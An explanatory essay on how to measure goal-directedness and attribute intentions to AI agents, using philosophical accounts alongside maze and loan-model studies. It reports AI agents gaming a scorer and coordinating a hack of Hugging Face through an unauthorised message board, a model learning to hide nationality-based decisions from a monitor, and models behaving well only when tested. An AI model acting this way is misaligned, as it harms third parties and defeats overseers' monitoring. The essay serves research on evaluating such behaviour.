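A system's notes and activations are not always available, so it would be useful to measure how far it pursues a goal from its behaviour alone. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this, based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They propose measuring how goal-directed a system is by how much the attribution helps.

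Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It sees which end the cheese is at, and then goes left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. To predict its choices, we imagine a creature that gets a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and which is otherwise as random as possible. It goes towards the cheese with probability

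*q* = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>).

The number β represents how reliably the creature pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost never misses. We can choose the β that best predicts our mouse. Here that is log 3, or about 1.1, which makes *q* equal to 0.9.

We then score this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, and subtract the score of someone who just guesses. In general, for one choice among *n* options, the measure is the largest value that any β can give to

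average of [log(probability predicted for the actual choice) − log(1/*n*)].

For the mouse, the prediction scores 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, which is about −0.325. Guessing scores log 0.5, about −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A mouse that always finds it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

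The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change a system's score, and a system can't score above zero for a goal it has no power to affect. The score is also lower when a goal is easier to reach by accident, since reaching it is then weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small simulated world from one square to as many as four, even a perfect strategy scored lower for reaching it.

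A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score instead. They also warn against applying the measure to a language model and the text it writes. If we allow any goal, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly that. Dennett's lectern, for example, would score very high for its supposed goal of staying where it is.

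Even with a sensible choice of goal, the measure does not show that the system represents that goal. One mouse might know where the cheese is, compare the routes and pick the one that leads there, while another has only acquired a habit of turning towards the smell. If each reaches the cheese nine times out of ten, both score 0.37. But if cheese had recently made them both ill, the planner would stay where it is, while the habitual mouse would still turn towards the smell. If the only route to the cheese began by leading away from it, the planner would take that route and the habitual mouse would run into a wall.

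An interpretationist can accept that these mice differ, because they behave differently once the situation changes. She should then measure their behaviour in many situations, not only in the corridor. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to the situations a system actually encounters, and that looking at its mechanism might reveal which goals would persist if the situation changed. For now, they think studying behaviour is more practical.

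### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both with an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The agent received a map of a maze as text and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But when the researchers reflected or rotated a maze, or swapped the start with the goal, they found no significant change in the agent's performance. If the agent had merely been following a habit, such as preferring to go up and to the right, it would have done better on some versions of a maze than on others.

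The researchers then put a locked door between the agent and the goal, and a key elsewhere in the maze. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The mouse with a habit would not make this sort of detour. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its runs. 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the agent collected the key in about two thirds of its runs.

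The agent may have had a second goal of collecting keys, but it is at least as likely that it had learned from puzzles and games to pick keys up, much as a person who has moved house may turn into her old street when she isn't thinking. Making the key harder to fetch would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that wanted keys should be willing to make some extra effort to get one. In either case, an agent may plan a sensible route to a goal and still have habits that interfere with it, so we can't neatly divide systems into those that plan and those that act from habit.

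Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including approximately where the agent and the goal were. The agent's moves broadly fitted this map. But the map could merely describe where the goal square is, just as a street map can show a station without sending anyone there. The probes also recovered plans of several moves, which are closer to a represented goal in the sense that matters here. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could shift the goal on the agent's internal map and the agent then walked to the wrong square.

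The agent's plans changed as it reasoned. Before it wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained more information about the layout and about moves further ahead. Afterwards, the information was more narrowly about the next move. An agent that replans its route at every step does not need to stick to an earlier decision. So it may pursue a goal steadily without having an intention in Bratman's sense, although it must have settled on each move by the time it makes it.

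### Does written reasoning give the agent's reasons?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so Anscombe's question of why an agent did something seems easy to answer by reading what it wrote.

What an agent writes affects what it does. Arghal and colleagues found that once their agent had written its reasoning, the model gave one move a probability close to 1, so they had to measure the agent's uncertainty by running it repeatedly and counting how often it chose each move. Most of the uncertainty had therefore disappeared by the end of the reasoning. This doesn't show that the text states the agent's reasons. A person can talk herself into buying a coat by listing its practical advantages, even though she wants it because her friend has one.

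Smith and colleagues discuss a model that shows how the two can differ. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues trained it to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The training data rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities in more critical language. Someone reading the summaries would see the criticisms but not that nationality had prompted them.

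Smith and colleagues don't think the result shows that the model was hiding its reasons. They compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have worked out what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. Similarly, the loan model may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely, because the model's training was so narrow. Either way, the summaries are misleading about what drove the decisions.

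Smith and colleagues think it is reasonable to use current models' written reasoning to classify what the models are doing, but doubt that this will be a complete solution in future. One reason for caution, as the loan model suggests, is that if developers penalise a model for mentioning something, it may learn to stop mentioning it while still being influenced by it. The best check is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the action changes with it, or to change a fact that the reasoning never mentions, such as the applicant's nationality, and see whether the action changes anyway.

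### A motive for the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

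The agents were being evaluated in ExploitGym, where a program scored their work. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the agents spent days working together to make the scorer accept cheats. Did they have a motive in the same sense that a burglar does?

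On Dennett's view, the agents had the goal of understanding the scorer if attributing that goal to them predicts what they did better than the alternatives do. They might instead have been looking for the answers to the test, or attacking whatever they could reach. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should have ignored valuable material unrelated to it and lost interest once they knew how it worked. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by giving some agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If those agents attacked just as often as the others, a desire to understand the scorer would explain very little.

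A representationalist would also require an internal state that represented the goal of finding out about the scorer and helped cause the attack. Searle's intention in action would likewise have to be an internal cause of the attack. Researchers might find such a state with probes and interventions like those used on the rhyming model, but they can't establish that it existed from an account of the agents' conduct and messages alone.

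On Bratman's view, the length of the episode matters because the agents pursued the same aim for days, found ways to achieve it and divided up the work, much as people do when they have settled on a plan. But about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own environment, so it is not obvious which of them had the intention. Perhaps few did, and the plan persisted because it was written on the board, as an agent's plan can persist in its notes. To find out, we would need to know whether an agent that had read the plan kept to it when something else looked more promising, or just responded to the latest message.

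Anscombe would ask what the agents knew they were doing. An agent might have been intentionally studying the scorer without knowing that it was breaking into a real company's systems, just as a man may intentionally saw a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Messages that agents wrote to one another to coordinate are better evidence of what they knew than explanations they gave afterwards, because other agents had to be able to act on the messages. These records still need checking, since according to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

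These accounts could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same agents. If the scorer explains the pattern of the attack, that is enough for Dennett to attribute an intention to the agents, but a representationalist would still have to look inside the model, and a follower of Anscombe would still have to find out what the agents knew. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness would not accept any of this evidence as sufficient.

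### Whether the risk depends on the motive

The attack did Hugging Face the same harm whether the agents intended it, acted from habit or, as some would say, only played the part of hackers. A system can also do harm without aiming at anything. For example, chatbots that flatter their users may strengthen the delusions of vulnerable people, a concern Smith and colleagues mention. Developers can measure how much a chatbot flatters people and change its training.

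They think a model that deceives strategically is a different kind of problem because it may adapt to the measurements. If it recognises that developers are testing it, it may behave well during the test and return to its own aims later. The cause of the behaviour matters a good deal here. Suppose developers close the route that the agents used in July. If the attack was a habit set off by a particular situation, removing that situation may be enough, but agents that represent a goal will look for another route. If the plan persists in their notes or on a shared board, they may also resume it after an interruption or pass it on to agents that had no part in making it.

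Anyone responsible for such agents needs to know how flexibly they pursue an outcome, whether they stick to a plan, and whether they behave differently when watched. Bratman's account is useful for working out what to look for. But developers can take precautions against a state that has all these effects without first deciding whether it is really an intention, or whether the agent feels anything when it succeeds.
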